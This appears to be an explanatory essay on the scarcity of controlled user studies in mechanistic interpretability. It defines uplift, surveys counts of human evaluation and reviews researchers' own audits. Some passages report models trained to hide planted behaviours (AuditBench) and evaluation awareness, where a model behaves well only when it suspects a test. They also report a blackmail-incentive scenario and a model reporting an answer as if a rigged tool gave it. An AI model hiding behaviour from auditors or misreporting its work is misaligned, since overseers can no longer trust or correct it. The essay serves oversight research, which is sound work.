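# The scarcity of controlled user studies in mechanistic interpretability

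## What a controlled user study of an interpretability tool is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Researchers do this partly for science and partly for oversight, meaning people's ability to notice, understand and correct what an AI system does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets goals for the field that include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, changing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. By the paper's definition, a person understands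 how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

A controlled user study directly measures whether a tool brings people closer to such a goal. It is an experiment that compares people who use the tool with people who use another tool or none, on the same measured task.

### What the tools give their users

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The layers of the network then update that list one after another. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, every layer adds its own output to what the earlier layers have left. Leaving out a rescaling step, the list at layer $\ell$ is

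$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

where the attention part moves information between tokens and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's list separately. These lists are the model's activations, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Activations change with every prompt, whereas the model's weights stay as training left them. An internals-based tool reads or changes activations or weights. A black-box tool uses only what goes into the model and what comes out.

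In an example from Rai and colleagues, the activations for the token "dog" might encode that the thing is an animal, a pet and four-legged. Researchers call such properties features. But nobody can see them by looking at the numbers, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes as opaque to a human reader. The main tools get around this problem in different ways.

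A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, such as activations from positive and negative film reviews. The user gets a score for one property, which someone had to choose in advance. A high score means the information is present in the activations, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the model may never use it.

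The logit lens needs no extra training. A model normally multiplies only its last layer's activations by a matrix $W_U$ to get scores for the next token. The lens multiplies a middle layer's activations $h_\ell$ by the same matrix, so the user can see which tokens score highest at that layer. The results can be misleading because middle layers may represent information in a form that $W_U$ does not fit.

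In activation patching, the user runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, those activations matter to the behaviour. The user has to decide which layer, component and token to patch.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks an activation into many features, few of them active at once. An encoder $E$ turns the activation into feature strengths $z = E(h)$, a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them, and training minimises the average of

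$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. For each token, the user gets a short list of active features. A person or another model has labelled each feature based on the texts that activate it most, so the label is a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers often subtract the average activation under one kind of prompt from the average under another, then add a multiple of the difference. The user can compare the steered model's replies with its normal ones. For example, the steered model might be more likely to refuse requests.

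The newest tools describe activations in ordinary English. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, uses two models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow close reconstruction. The output of these tools is convenient to read but sometimes false. For example, the description of an activation from a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions.

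Users have to act on a tool's output before it becomes a finding about a model. If the tool labels a feature "flattery", for example, someone has to decide that the feature is worth investigating, test it and draw the right conclusion. A technically sound tool can still fail if users get any of these steps wrong, and only a test with users can catch that failure.

### The parts of a controlled study

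Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a browser for SAE features helps its auditors. An auditor is a person or AI agent who examines a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, and here the auditors are people. In each audit, one auditor receives five chat models that look alike and has an hour to name the flaw planted in one of them, such as agreeing with users who are mistaken. Twenty auditors do ten audits each, with new models and a different flaw every time, and they have the browser in half of the 200 audits.

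The choice of users limits what the laboratory can learn. If it wants to know about its own safety staff, they should take part, because a result from undergraduates might not apply to them.

Researchers can score the task only if they know the correct answer. That rules out most real cases, since no one has a full list of the flaws in a deployed model. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms covering 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. They trained the models on either conversations that displayed the behaviour or documents that described it. The models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to do so. They then checked that each model still showed its behaviour more strongly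 than the original model did.

Studies with known answers are somewhat less realistic, because a planted flaw may leave traces that a naturally occurring one would not. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods partly because earlier work had found that simple interpretability techniques could expose the training material of some models trained on documents. A tool could do well on such models for reasons that have little to do with real audits.

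Auditors in the comparison group, who don't have the browser, still need a way to investigate the models. In the example, both groups can chat with all five models. *AuditBench* follows this pattern with AI agents as auditors. Every agent can write system prompts and hold conversations, some also get a tool, and the difference in their results is the tool's "marginal value". A tougher comparison would give the auditors without the browser a good black-box tool. This would measure whether the browser helps more than that tool, rather than whether it adds anything to chat, and a laboratory that already has the black-box tool should care mostly about the tougher comparison.

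The study must randomly assign which audits include the browser. If auditors chose for themselves, they might use it only on cases they had already failed to solve, which would make it look useless. Or the best auditors might also be the most eager to try new tools, which would make it look better than it is. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the two sets of audits, and these tend to shrink as the number of audits grows. The auditors must also keep their answers to themselves, because a discovery made with the browser could help a colleague working without it and make the browser's effect harder to measure.

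Researchers should choose the outcome measure before the study starts. Here, the measure is whether the auditor names the right model, which random guessing would achieve one time in five. Researchers could also record the time taken or how sure the auditor was. *AuditBench* uses a more open task. The agent sees a single model, without a list of possible flaws, and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A language model then judges whether any guess matches.

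### Uplift

Uplift is the difference in performance on a task with the tool and without it. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if audit $i$ ends with the right answer and 0 if it does not. Every audit has two possible results, one for each condition, and over $N$ audits

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,Y_i(\text{with tool}) - Y_i(\text{without tool})\,\right]$$

Invented numbers make the definition easier to handle. Imagine that someone could see both possible results for each of 100 audits:

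| | Right without the tool | Wrong without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the tool | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong with the tool | 5 | 35 |

Auditors get 60 of 100 audits right with the tool and 45 without it, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. Of these audits, 20 succeed only with the tool and 5 succeed only without it, perhaps because a misleading feature label led the auditor to the wrong model. An uplift of zero could mean that the tool never changes the result, or that it helps and harms equally often.

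Nobody can fill in this table from observation, because each audit happens only once. An auditor who has found the flaw with the browser cannot search for it again without the browser, since she now knows the answer. Giving her a new case or giving the old case to a colleague does not solve this, because the change of case or person could also affect the result. So when one auditor finds one flaw with a tool, that success alone does not show that she would have missed the flaw without it. On the numbers above, two thirds of the successes with the tool would have happened anyway.

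Random assignment gets around this by estimating the browser's average effect across audits rather than its effect on any one audit. Auditors with the browser should get about 60% right and auditors without it about 45%, so the estimated average effect should be about 15 percentage points. Studies with AI agents are somewhat easier, because researchers can rerun the same agent on the same case with no memory of its earlier attempt. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times for every combination of model and tool set-up.

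Barez and colleagues propose nearly the same quantity as a standard measure for the field. Their "explanation utility" is the probability that a person correctly predicts a model's behaviour with an explanation, minus the probability without one. This difference is the uplift if people were randomly assigned to see the explanation. Otherwise, it may reflect differences between the groups. They define a parallel "debugging utility" for whether people can fix a model's errors. Predicting behaviour tests whether people understand a model, fixing errors tests whether they can correct it, and the five-model audit tests whether they notice that something is wrong. A tool could help with one of these parts of oversight and not the others.

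### Three levels of evaluation

Most evaluations of interpretability tools are very different from the audit study. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies evaluations into three levels, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task with the system. For example, doctors would use a diagnostic aid to make diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count a shortened or partial version of the task, as long as experts in the field perform it. The five-model audit is application-grounded if its participants are working auditors, and its main simplification is that the flaw is planted.

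Human-grounded evaluation still tests people, but on a simpler task. The participants can be lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. They might see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output or say how the input would have to change to produce a different one. For the SAE browser, students could read the active features and guess whether the model is about to agree with a mistaken user.

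Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal measure, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations and how few features it needs, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or measure being used. They also accept it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. *AuditBench* is hard to place in their scheme because its task resembles the real one but its auditors are not people.

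They advise that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." A paper that claims a better training method for SAEs can use reconstruction error as evidence, but one that claims to help auditors needs to test this with auditors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. A controlled study also needs a comparison. If a professional tries a tool on a real case without a comparison, the evaluation is at the most realistic level but does not measure uplift.

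### Four kinds of human study

Even among studies with human participants, several kinds pass under the name of "human evaluation". They ask different things of the people who take part:

| Kind of study | What a participant does with the SAE browser | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rating explanations | Scores how well the label "flattery" fits the texts that activate a feature | Whether explanations seem clear and apt |
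| Stating preferences | Says which of two browsers she would rather use | What people like |
| Testing usability | Looks up a given feature while a researcher notes errors and delays | Whether people can operate the tool |
| Measuring task performance | Names the flawed model, with or without the browser | Uplift |

In this field, ratings have the particular weakness that a rater who sees only an explanation cannot tell whether it matches the model's actual mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers often demonstrate how understandable a method's outputs are and pay less attention to whether they match the mechanism, which rewards explanations for being persuasive. Preferences are even less directly related to the task. Usability does affect performance, since a clumsy interface can make a good method ineffective, and it makes sense to fix the interface before running an expensive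 experiment. But an auditor may use the browser without difficulty and still learn nothing that helps her find the flaw. Even a study that measures task performance needs a comparison condition to measure uplift, because a 60% success rate with the browser means little without knowing the success rate without it.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether measures that are easier to collect, such as trust and preference, are a rough guide to how well people make decisions with an AI's help. Participants looked at pictures of meals and decided whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation, so the researchers could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanation. They recorded correct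 decisions, trust, preference and mental effort in the same experiment. Participants preferred and trusted one style of explanation more, but were worse at spotting the AI's errors when they used it.

A companion experiment used the same meals but asked participants to predict what the AI would decide. This also measured task performance, but its results did not predict those of the decision experiment. Uplift is always specific to a task. A tool that helps people predict a model's next answer provides real uplift in prediction, but it takes a separate experiment to find out whether the tool also helps an auditor pick out the flawed model among five.

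## How rare controlled user studies are, and why

Nobody seems to have counted controlled user studies specifically. Researchers have instead counted papers on explainable AI (XAI) that test a method on people in any way. XAI covers every attempt to make AI systems understandable, from mechanistic interpretability to black-box techniques. The published shares range from under 1% to about 20%, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers counted.

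### Three counts and why they disagree

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest share in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a librarian designing a search of the publication database Scopus for papers whose title or abstract mentions explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI. The search returned 18,254 papers, of which 253 also had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the rest, 109 had not tested their method on anyone and 128 had, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. The team had expected 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where its members work.

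*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which argues for settling the foundations of explainability research before inventing more methods, found that 11% of 617 explainability papers claimed to have run a user study with real people. The papers came from six meetings of the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. The researchers searched abstracts by keyword, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explainability and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each, including whether it claimed a user study.

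Suh and colleagues cite an older review, by Nauta and colleagues, in which the rate was higher still. Of the 300 papers reviewed from leading AI conferences, one in five evaluated its method with users.

The 0.7% figure is a lower bound, because Suh and colleagues looked for human tests only in the 253 papers that used one of their search phrases and counted the other 18,001 as untested. The phrases pair "human" or "user" with words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but they don't include "user study" or "participants". A paper whose abstract described its human evaluation only as "a user study with 40 participants" would therefore count as having none. The team accepts that the search could be well off, but points out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%.

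There is some reason to think the error is large. For *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) searched five years of papers from nine conference series in machine learning and human-computer interaction (HCI). Their search terms included "user study" and "participant", and they found 97 papers that tested explanations on people. If Suh and colleagues had caught every such paper, those nine conferences would account for three quarters of all the human tests in Scopus over a decade, which is hard to believe.

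The two teams also divided by different totals. The 18,254 papers include any that mention explainable AI in the abstract, whereas the 617 are all mainly about explainability and were accepted at a selective conference.

The 11% figure also has problems. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out HCI conferences, where they note that user studies are more common. They also relied on a language model's labels. When they answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, they agreed with the model on 22. The labels covered 20 different questions, so this was about one check per question, and the error rate on the user-study question is unknown. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for even 5% of the papers without a user study, more than four of the eleven percentage points would be spurious. When the team applied the same method to two other 2025 conferences, they found user studies in 19% of 79 explainability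 papers at CVPR (computer vision) and 20% of 108 at ACL (language), though both samples were small.

Probably between one in ten and one in five explainability papers at AI conferences involve people in their evaluation. The share that measures uplift must be lower, since the counts behind this estimate all include studies that collect only ratings or preferences. Suh and colleagues complain that many of their 128 papers did little more than ask people whether an explanation was explainable.

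### No count for mechanistic interpretability alone

None of these figures is specific to mechanistic interpretability, and no one appears to have published one that is. Moshkovitz and colleagues come closest. They found that mechanistic interpretability was the main topic of 19% of their papers, but they did not report how many of those papers were also among the 11% with user studies. The two totals leave almost everything open:

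$$0 \;\le\; P(\text{user study} \mid \text{mechanistic}) \;\le\; \frac{0.11}{0.19} \approx 0.58$$

The share of mechanistic interpretability papers with a user study could be anywhere from zero, if none of the sample's user studies were in such papers, to more than half, if all of them were. It would be 11% if user studies were as common in these papers as in the rest, but that is an assumption. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 8% of the papers at ICML 2023 and 30% at ICLR 2025, while the share of all papers with user studies stayed between 9% and 11% across the conferences. With about a hundred papers per conference, these results don't reliably show whether the rate among mechanistic papers was zero or average. Moshkovitz and colleagues have already labeled every paper for both topic and user studies, so they could narrow the range with one cross-tabulation.

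The search that produced the 0.7% is even less informative about mechanistic interpretability. It matched only abstracts that used "XAI" or had a word like "interpretability" right next to "AI" or "machine learning". An abstract about the "mechanistic interpretability of language models" would not have matched, so the 18,254 papers probably left out a good part of the field.

Researchers have surveyed the field systematically on other questions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) followed a standard literature-mapping protocol and recorded each paper's model type, technique, code availability and model size, but not whether anyone had tested the technique with users. A pilot study for *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) graded papers by whether their methods were strong enough to support their causal claims. Either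 project could have added a column for human evaluation with little extra work.

The belief that controlled user studies are rare in mechanistic interpretability is based on the judgement of people who have looked for them. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, reviewed the literature before building a browser tool that lets non-experts use the logit lens and activation patching. They concluded that "almost all evidence about how users read interpretability output comes from elsewhere", mostly from work on methods that score how much each part of an input mattered to a prediction. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, describe existing work that combines mechanistic interpretability and HCI as "limited". Of the eleven interfaces they list as examples, only three are for lay users.

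Some controlled user studies do exist. One of those three interfaces is TalkTuner, which lets people see and change what a chatbot has inferred about them, and Huang and colleagues report that its developers found benefits for users. Lincroft and colleagues tested their own tool in a randomised comparison with 61 participants. People who have looked for such studies judge that there are few, but there is not yet enough evidence to give a percentage.

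### Causes shared with the rest of explainable AI

User studies are scarce across explainability research at machine-learning conferences, and apparently less so at HCI conferences, so part of the reason is probably how machine-learning research works in general. When Suh and colleagues presented their count at an HCI conference, researchers from outside AI, in medicine and in privacy and security, told them that their fields had the same problem.

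Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, give the most systematic account of the barriers, though they set out to explain a slightly different shortage. They ask why interpretability findings so seldom lead anyone to make a decision outside interpretability research, and they find barriers of three sorts:

- **Incentives.** Conferences do not require evidence of practical value and do not much reward it, and the field has no clear signal of success.
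- **Methods.** Papers often fail to say what anyone could do with a finding, use simplified tasks and small models, and skip comparisons with simpler alternatives.
- **Deployment.** The techniques demand expertise that outsiders lack, and most of them need access to a model's weights and activations.

A user study is one way to demonstrate practical value, so barriers to practical value plausibly hinder user studies too. This is an inference, and the evidence for it varies a good deal by barrier.

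There is some evidence that publication incentives discourage user studies. Orgad and colleagues argue that reviewers can accept a paper for a new method alone and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Consistent with this, 77% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed proposed a new method. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model really does, 11% included user studies. But we can't tell from accepted papers what reviewers rejected. To establish that incentives are the cause, someone would need to compare review outcomes for similar papers with and without user studies.

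Reviewers are probably not the only reason controlled user studies are rare. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls helping to organise a 2023 NeurIPS workshop that asked specifically for applications of XAI, and the organisers were surprised by how few applications papers they received. Orgad and colleagues report something similar from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were flagged as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer. Researchers may well plan their projects for the main conferences, in which case a workshop's call for papers comes too late to change what they do. Both examples concern practical applications in general, which need not involve a user study.

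The most obvious explanation is that user studies are expensive and slow, but surprisingly little data supports it. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies for these reasons, but only "anecdotally". User studies almost certainly do take more time and labor than automated measurements. The audit experiment described in the previous section takes 200 hours of skilled work, plus the time to train the flawed models, whereas a computer can calculate an SAE's reconstruction error overnight without anyone's involvement.

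The tool may also need work before a study is worth running. Lincroft and colleagues started with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, then gave a first version of PatchLens to ten more. Nine of the ten rated it on a standard usability questionnaire. The average score was 51.9, below the benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. The team revised the tool again before the main experiment.

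HCI researchers face these costs too but run user studies more often, so cost alone can't explain the shortage. Cost probably deters researchers most when they can publish without a user study, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of incentives.

Many researchers acknowledge the lack of an agreed task. Srinivas contrasts XAI with computer vision, where everyone accepted that better results on ImageNet, a contest in classifying photographs, meant progress. Orgad and colleagues draw the same contrast with machine learning as a whole, where new methods must show gains on established benchmarks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, lists principled frameworks for evaluating mechanistic claims among the things the field has yet to develop.

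Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of XAI methods, and 44% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Only four of the 34 had evaluated their explanations with a user study. Most respondents were academics, and people who found the methods useful may have been more inclined to answer.

The lack of an agreed task could easily discourage experiments with people, because each team has to invent a task, build the cases and defend the scoring, and then cannot compare its result with anyone else's. An agreed task might lead to more user studies, or it might only lead to more automatic benchmarks. Orgad and colleagues welcome two recent benchmarks, AxBench for steering and MIB for locating the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. Both compare methods with one another rather than comparing people with and without a method.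 *AuditBench*, with its planted flaws, could be a common task for human auditors, but the paper uses it to test AI agents.

### Causes in the field's own history

Mechanistic interpretability took its name and many of its habits from the Circuits programme, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began publishing in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, traces it to Chris Olah, who led the early work. At the time, most interpretability research on images produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Critics were showing that these maps could mislead, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from saliency maps.

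Researchers modelled the programme on natural science. Azizi Search's *Mechanistic interpretability*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes the opening paper as describing "an approach inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology", with features in the role of cells. In the early studies of individual neurons that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers worked similarly, examining neurons by hand and reporting what they saw.

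Researchers who consider a claim about a circuit correct if it matches the network, whatever a reader does with it afterwards, have no particular reason to recruit users. The standard procedure, as Sawant and Krejčí describe it, involves no one but the researchers. It is a cycle in which they break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and validate the proposal against the network's behaviour, for example by activation patching.

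Attempts to make the field stricter can reflect this outlook too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents a system that reruns interpretability experiments and checks whether they are coherent and whether their results reproduce and generalise. These checks are useful for judging whether a finding is true, but they don't test whether it helps anyone. Even Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want far more human evaluation, say their criticism is not mainly aimed at research that studies model internals for scientific understanding.

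There is good evidence that this self-image exists, but the claim that it keeps researchers from running user studies is conjecture. User studies are also rare in the wider explainability literature, even though most of it did not grow out of the circuits work and it is often explicitly intended to help users. The self-image could therefore explain at most why mechanistic interpretability has even fewer, and without a count for the field, nobody knows whether it does.

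Another historical explanation is that the community developed largely apart from researchers who run experiments on people. Saphra and Wiegreffe document its separation from one neighbouring field, natural language processing (NLP). NLP researchers had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016, and by 2020 they had a popular workshop and a dedicated ACL track on the subject. Many who took up mechanistic interpretability after 2021 came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some in the wider AI safety community argued against publishing at all, because findings might speed up the development of dangerous systems.

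Saphra and Wiegreffe give evidence that the separation did harm. NLP researchers publicly complained that newcomers were reinventing probing and other established methods, and ignoring the better baselines that came out of earlier disputes about them. It seems plausible that a community that missed five years of work on its own topic also missed what HCI researchers know about testing tools on people.

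However, Saphra and Wiegreffe write about NLP and say almost nothing about HCI, so extending their argument to HCI is conjecture. Rong and colleagues lend it some indirect support by citing an earlier observation that XAI was developing separately in the machine-learning and HCI communities, as does the "limited" overlap that Huang and colleagues found. The separation is not complete, though. Harvard's Insight and Interaction Lab, for example, tries to make the inner workings of language models legible to their users (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

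Separation also doesn't explain why explainability papers at NeurIPS or ICML outside the circuits tradition so rarely include users. Most machine-learning researchers, whichever community they belong to, may never learn how to run an experiment on people, but none of these sources measures that.

### Users, code and access

One possible reason for the scarcity is that mechanistic interpretability does not seem to have many professional users outside the field. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, four had worked with mechanistic interpretability in the project they described, compared with 24 who had used methods that score the importance of inputs. Huang and colleagues observe that where interfaces to model internals exist, they mainly benefit auditors and safety researchers. A study of oversight should recruit these people, but they are few, busy and often acquainted with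 whoever built the tool. No source gives their number, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The shortage would mainly limit studies with experts, since a team could still test whether a tool helps students predict a model's answers.

The need for specialist code shrinks the pool of potential study participants. Orgad and colleagues say that users must understand model internals deeply and know particular programming libraries, and that outsiders rarely adopt the techniques when something simpler is available. Both the libraries and the models differ in how they work. *nnterp* (2025), which introduces a library meant to reduce the problem, says that each model architecture on Hugging Face, the main public repository, has its own internal structure and names for its components. Code written for one model may need changes before it runs on another.

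The workshop that preceded PatchLens provides the best direct evidence on this barrier. The 13 philosophy students, none with a background in machine-learning research, worked through a programming notebook on the logit lens and then explored a question of their own. Ten completed the exercise, and nine of those found signs of something potentially interesting. One student investigated whether gender stereotypes appear in a model's middle layers. The student gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:", and found that "steward" ranked high in several layers before the final prediction, "co", which was presumably the start of "copilot".

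Participants had difficulty with the code because they had to read function definitions and chain commands together even when their question was simple. But Lincroft and colleagues concluded that designing an experiment was harder. Participants could write a single prompt and read the result, but they did not know how to test whether it held in general. One produced more variants than they could look at. The student with the pilot example did not know how to draw firm conclusions about the model from what they had found.

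The need to write code is the easier problem to fix. In PatchLens, a user patches an activation by dragging one grid cell onto another, without programming. A researcher in 2026 could therefore test such techniques on lay people, but the participants would still need help posing a question and interpreting the answer. For auditors who write code every day, the libraries are only an inconvenience, which can hardly explain why nobody has put these auditors in an experiment. Thirteen philosophers at a summer school are also a weak basis for generalising about anyone else.

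Interviews with working researchers would be a better guide to what holds back expert users, and the Northeastern University group behind PatchLens set out to conduct some. Its *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (3 November 2025) invites researchers in mechanistic interpretability and other fields to talk for 15 to 30 minutes about how they use interpretability techniques, what they think of them and where they run into trouble. The group has apparently not published any findings. Interviews could not measure uplift, but they could replace some of the guesswork about causes, especially if the group also asked participants why they do not test their tools on other people.

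The last barrier Orgad and colleagues list is closed model weights. The companies that own many of the most capable models keep weights and activations private, so outsiders cannot use most internals-based tools on those models. Orgad and colleagues note the tension, since worry about powerful models is a large part of why people do interpretability research.

Closed weights only weakly explain the shortage of user studies, though, because experimenters can use open models. Lincroft and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which ran on a shared research service so that participants needed only a browser. Closed weights do limit which models an independent team can study, and therefore how far its results apply to the systems people worry about most. A controlled study of auditors working on a closed model's internals needs the cooperation of the company that owns the model, and that company's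 staff may have built the tools being tested.

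## What researchers learn from testing tools on themselves

With so few controlled user studies, much of the evidence that interpretability tools are useful comes from the people who make them. In a researcher-as-user case study, people who built a tool, or know it well, use it on an example they chose and describe what they found. Some of these case studies are good evidence about how a model works, but they are much weaker evidence about how much the tool would help an auditor.

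### The steps of a case study

Researchers who test a tool on themselves choose a behaviour, inspect the model's internals, form a hypothesis, intervene to check it, and report the result. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised "Austin".

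The researchers used an attribution graph, which maps the features active on one prompt and how strongly each affects the others and the answer. The graph describes a more readable stand-in for the model, so it only suggests what the model itself does. The researchers grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and saw a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

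Researchers make subjective choices at most of these steps. They pick the prompt, name the features, and decide which graphs to publish and how far to simplify them. But Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before measuring what the interventions did, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

### An audit with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several audits in which Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. In one audit, the researchers studied early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic.

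The researchers were about as well prepared as users can be. Their team had built the tool, and they had access to the model's weights and training data. They already had transcripts that clearly showed the problem, but they didn't know why it happened.

In one transcript, a distressed user wrote in English that their mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic first described the investigation of this reply in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a safety report. In the card, the tool used is called an "activation oracle", although it wrote free descriptions of activations rather than answering questions. Its description of the activation at the word "next" already included the phrase "the text opens with Russian". The model processes text from left to right, so the later word "vodka" could not have influenced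 that activation.

The researchers checked this in several ways. An SAE feature for Russia became active on the same word, which makes it less likely that the tool had invented the connection. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also ran the tool on five transcripts, each of which switched into a different language, and counted how often the tool's descriptions named each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and they almost never mentioned other foreign languages, as they would have if the tool had been naming languages at random.

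The model seemed so fixed on the user's "real" language that the researchers suspected a fault in its training data. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found training examples like this. They would have to retrain the model without these examples to prove that they caused the language switching, but anyone with access to the data could confirm that the fault was real.

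It is harder to say whether the researchers needed the tool. A model that answers English prompts in Russian might lead an engineer to search the training data for English prompts with Russian replies, without looking at activations. A careful reader might also have noticed that the prompts sounded translated. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 identified the native language of people writing essays in English from the text alone, much more accurately than the small model Qwen3-8B did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a tool that only answers questions could hardly have led them to the same observation, because they would not have known what to ask. They may be right, but they made this judgement after learning the answer, and a question-answering tool is only one of the alternatives.

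### Two accounts of the same investigation

Another audit shows how hard it can be to tell what a tool contributed. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it.

The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues starts with the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions suggest that the model had worked out 491 in advance and looked back at its own answer. An attribution graph then supports this. The system card gives a different order. SAE features related to deception first made the researchers suspect a deliberate lie, and the attribution graph then pointed to the more innocent explanation. The autoencoder's descriptions came last, as further evidence that the model registered the discrepancy after answering.

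Both accounts may be accurate but incomplete. But the paper presents the case as an example of generating hypotheses with the tool, and according to the earlier account, the researchers got their main hypothesis from the graph. A controlled study would avoid this problem.

### From single transcripts to a measurement

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went beyond individual cases in studying evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass its safety checks and still misbehave in use. The researchers could not observe what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the tool's descriptions changed too.

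For each transcript, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's replies and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

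This is better evidence than a striking transcript, because the researchers made predictions that could have failed. The experiment also exposed a weakness in the tool. In a scenario that gave the model an incentive to commit blackmail, the tool detected less awareness than the model's output explicitly showed, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. The experiment validates a measurement but does not compare auditors with and without the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that simply asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation might work as well.

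### What a single case leaves open

One success can prove that something is possible. The language-switching audit, for example, is strong evidence that natural language autoencoders can point researchers to a real fault. An intervention can also show that changing a particular representation has the predicted effect, at least on the prompts tested.

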